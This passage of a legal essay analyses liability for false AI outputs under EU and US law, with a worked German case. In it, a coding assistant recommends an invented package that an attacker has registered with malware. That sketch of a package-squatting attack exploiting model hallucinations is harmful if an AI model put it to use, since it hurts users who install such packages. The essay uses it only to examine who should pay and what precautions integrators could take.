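The licence must let people freely run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software. As with the AI Act's exemption, the licences of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 probably qualify and Kimi K3's probably doesn't. But it is unclear whether weights count as open-source software if the developer keeps the training data and code secret.

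The second half is harder to apply to a company. Under the Directive, a supply can be commercial even when it is free. Two clear examples of commercial supply in the introductory notes are charging a price and asking for personal data that the supplier will use for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Uploading software to a public library such as Hugging Face isn't commercial by itself.

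A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt. Moonshot isn't exempt for its paid service. It is harder to say whether a company is exempt for weights it gives away while selling access to the same model. The company could argue that the download is a separate gift, and a claimant could reply that it advertises the paid service. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU cybersecurity law from the same year, supports the claimant. Its notes treat software as commercial if the supplier uses it as a platform to earn money from other services. A court might well follow that approach, but the product liability rules don't require it.

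The exemption protects the developer, but the victim may still be compensated. An integrator that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software as well as in the rest of the product.

### American law and the bills before legislators

In the United States, someone harmed by a false answer can sue for negligence, product liability or defamation, depending on the harm. Contract and consumer protection claims are also possible. State law governs most of these claims, so results vary by state.

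A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure. Walters failed on the second point because he had no evidence of what reasonable care required. A claimant could now provide that evidence for some kinds of error. For example, an integrator whose coding assistant installs packages without checking their age has ignored an easy and well-known precaution.

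US product liability law, like EU law, is hard to apply to information. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because it held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit over the design of a chatbot app to proceed after a teenager's death. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The case later settled, so it is only weak support for suing a developer over someone else's product.

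More cases about physical harm are coming. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, which OpenAI also ran, caused a man to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

In defamation cases, a private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice. A federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that the law doesn't protect text a company's AI generates.

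Disclaimers helped OpenAI because the journalist had seen them. In Starbuck's case, the judge declined to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because the record didn't show which users saw which warning. People who use an integrator's chatbot built on an open-weight model probably haven't seen the warning in the developer's model card, so the integrator has to display its own.

Legislators have proposed several ways to divide liability:

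- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue developers for defective AI systems. A deployer (the company using or offering the system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits.
- The RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems for clients. In return, developers would have to publish documentation that includes known failures. The professional would remain responsible for checking the answer.
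- A New York bill from 2025 would make companies liable for harmful false information from their chatbots, but would leave out developers that only license the technology to them.
- California has already passed a narrower law, in force since January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was more to blame.

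The Senate bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, unless they pass first. The RISE Act would not suit open-weight models well, because a developer might publish an excellent list of failures for its own weights, but the list would not cover a fine-tuned version that a hospital's supplier used.

### The invented package costs someone money

Suppose the coding assistant from the first section goes on sale in Germany in January 2027, and Germany's new law is in force. The assistant uses a fine-tuned open-weight model hosted by an outside company. It recommends a package that the model invented, and an attacker has already registered that name and uploaded malware under it.

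A hobbyist installs the package while writing a program to sort family photos. The malware destroys the photos, which cost €1,200 to restore, and steals a password that the attacker uses to take €3,000. The hobbyist could sue several companies under the Directive:

| Party | Ground | What the hobbyist must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | It made the assistant | The assistant was unsafe and this led to the lost photos | A package name is only information |
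| Fine-tuner | It made a defective component or substantially modified the base model | The fine-tune made the assistant unsafe | It published the fine-tune free, outside any business |
| Host | Its service was a defective component | Its settings or quantization made the assistant unsafe | Its copy behaves like the original |
| Base developer | It made a defective component | The published weights made the assistant unsafe | The release was exempt, or came before the deadline |

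The integrator is the best defendant for the hobbyist to sue. The hobbyist should argue that the assistant was badly designed because it didn't check how new the package was, not that it gave a false name. This argument is strongest if the assistant is an agent that ran the installation command itself. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the integrator's liability, but a court could reduce the damages if the hobbyist carelessly ignored a clear warning.

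If the hobbyist wins, the integrator owes the €1,200 for the photos, though there may be no loss to compensate if they had a free backup. The integrator probably doesn't owe the stolen €3,000 under the Directive, because that loss came from the password and not from the damage to the files. The hobbyist would need a contract or negligence claim to recover it.

The integrator can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. Suppose an investigator runs the original request 200 times on each version of the model. The base model suggests the invented package twice, the fine-tune 60 times and the host's copy 62 times. The host is unlikely to be responsible, since its copy behaves almost exactly like the fine-tune. If the fine-tuning added errors without removing any, the chance that it caused this particular one is:

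(fine-tune's rate − base model's rate) / fine-tune's rate = (30% − 1%) / 30% = 97%

If the base model had suggested the package in 20% of runs, the result would be only 33%. The integrator would then struggle to show that the fine-tuning probably caused the error, even though the fine-tuning made such errors more common.

Suppose a programmer at a bank installs the same package, and the bank spends €400,000 investigating the attack and restoring its records. The bank can't use the Directive, because it is a company and the records were for business. Its main claim is under its contract with the integrator. It has to prove that the assistant recommended the package, that the programmer installed it because of the recommendation, and that the integrator broke a promise or failed to take the care the contract required. It also has to prove how much the attack cost.

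The contract may also cap what the integrator owes. If the cap is one year's fees and the bank pays €30,000 a year, the bank recovers at most €30,000 and bears the other €370,000. The integrator can point out that the bank could have kept a list of approved packages.

Suing the fine-tuner or the base developer would be difficult, since the bank has no contract with either. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, though the bank could argue that the damaged records were its property. American courts often apply a similar limit. A bank that wants more protection has to negotiate for it before buying the assistant.

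### Testing the arguments about who should pay

The simplest argument is based on control: each company should pay for the errors it could have prevented. An open-weight developer would then not have to pay for errors caused by a host's broken template. The argument is less convincing when a developer publishes weights it knows are dangerously unreliable, because it chose to give up control. Control also doesn't help much in deciding who should pay when several companies could have prevented the same error. The fine-tuner could have tested its model, the integrator could have checked the package, and the bank could have kept an approved list.

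Many economists would put the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose invented packages cause €10 million of losses a year across all products built on one model. The developer could halve the losses by spending €2 million on retraining, or each integrator could prevent 80% of its share by spending €5,000 on a check. With 100 integrators, the checks cost €500,000 and prevent €8 million of losses, a net saving of €7.5 million compared with €3 million from retraining. With 2,000 integrators, the checks cost €10 million, more than they save, so retraining is better.

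Who should pay also depends on the type of error. An integrator can check whether a software package exists, but can't reliably check whether a senator has ever been accused of a crime. Better training or filtering may be the cheaper way to prevent false accusations. A rule that always makes the same party pay will therefore be wrong for some errors.

**Ability to pay.** A victim who wins a judgment against a two-person company may collect nothing. The Directive therefore makes each liable company responsible for the whole amount, so the victim can collect from the richest one. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others, but bears the loss if they have no money. This helps victims but could make a large developer pay for a mistake that was mainly a small integrator's. Compulsory insurance would be another solution, though insurers would need error rates that many developers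 don't publish.

The problem could get worse if software can own companies. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials have proposed a legal form that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself would then be less strange, but a victim would gain little from suing a firm with no money.

A German hobbyist would find it hard to collect money from a developer in China. If a product's maker is outside the EU, the Directive also lets victims sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Under either approach, a local company bears the risk. That is reasonable for an integrator, which chose the model and profits from it, but it also gives integrators a reason to prefer developers that promise to share the cost of claims. This would favour large American developers over Chinese ones and universities,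 even where the American models are no more reliable.

The developer of a closed model can include the cost of expected claims in its price. If false answers cost it $1 per 1,000 uses, it can charge $1 more for every 1,000 uses. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from most copies and doesn't know how many there are. If other companies' customers used the model a billion times at the same rate of claims, the developer would owe $1 million for products it had never seen. Many universities and small companies would stop publishing models if they faced such bills.

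If nobody includes the cost of harm from false outputs, a free model looks cheaper than it is, and the victims bear that cost. Making the integrator pay puts the cost into the price of the product and leaves the developer free to publish. But the developer then has little reason to improve its training unless integrators choose models by their error rates, which they can do only if someone publishes those rates. A developer that hides a serious fault it knows about shouldn't be protected from liability, since integrators can't guard against a fault they can't discover.
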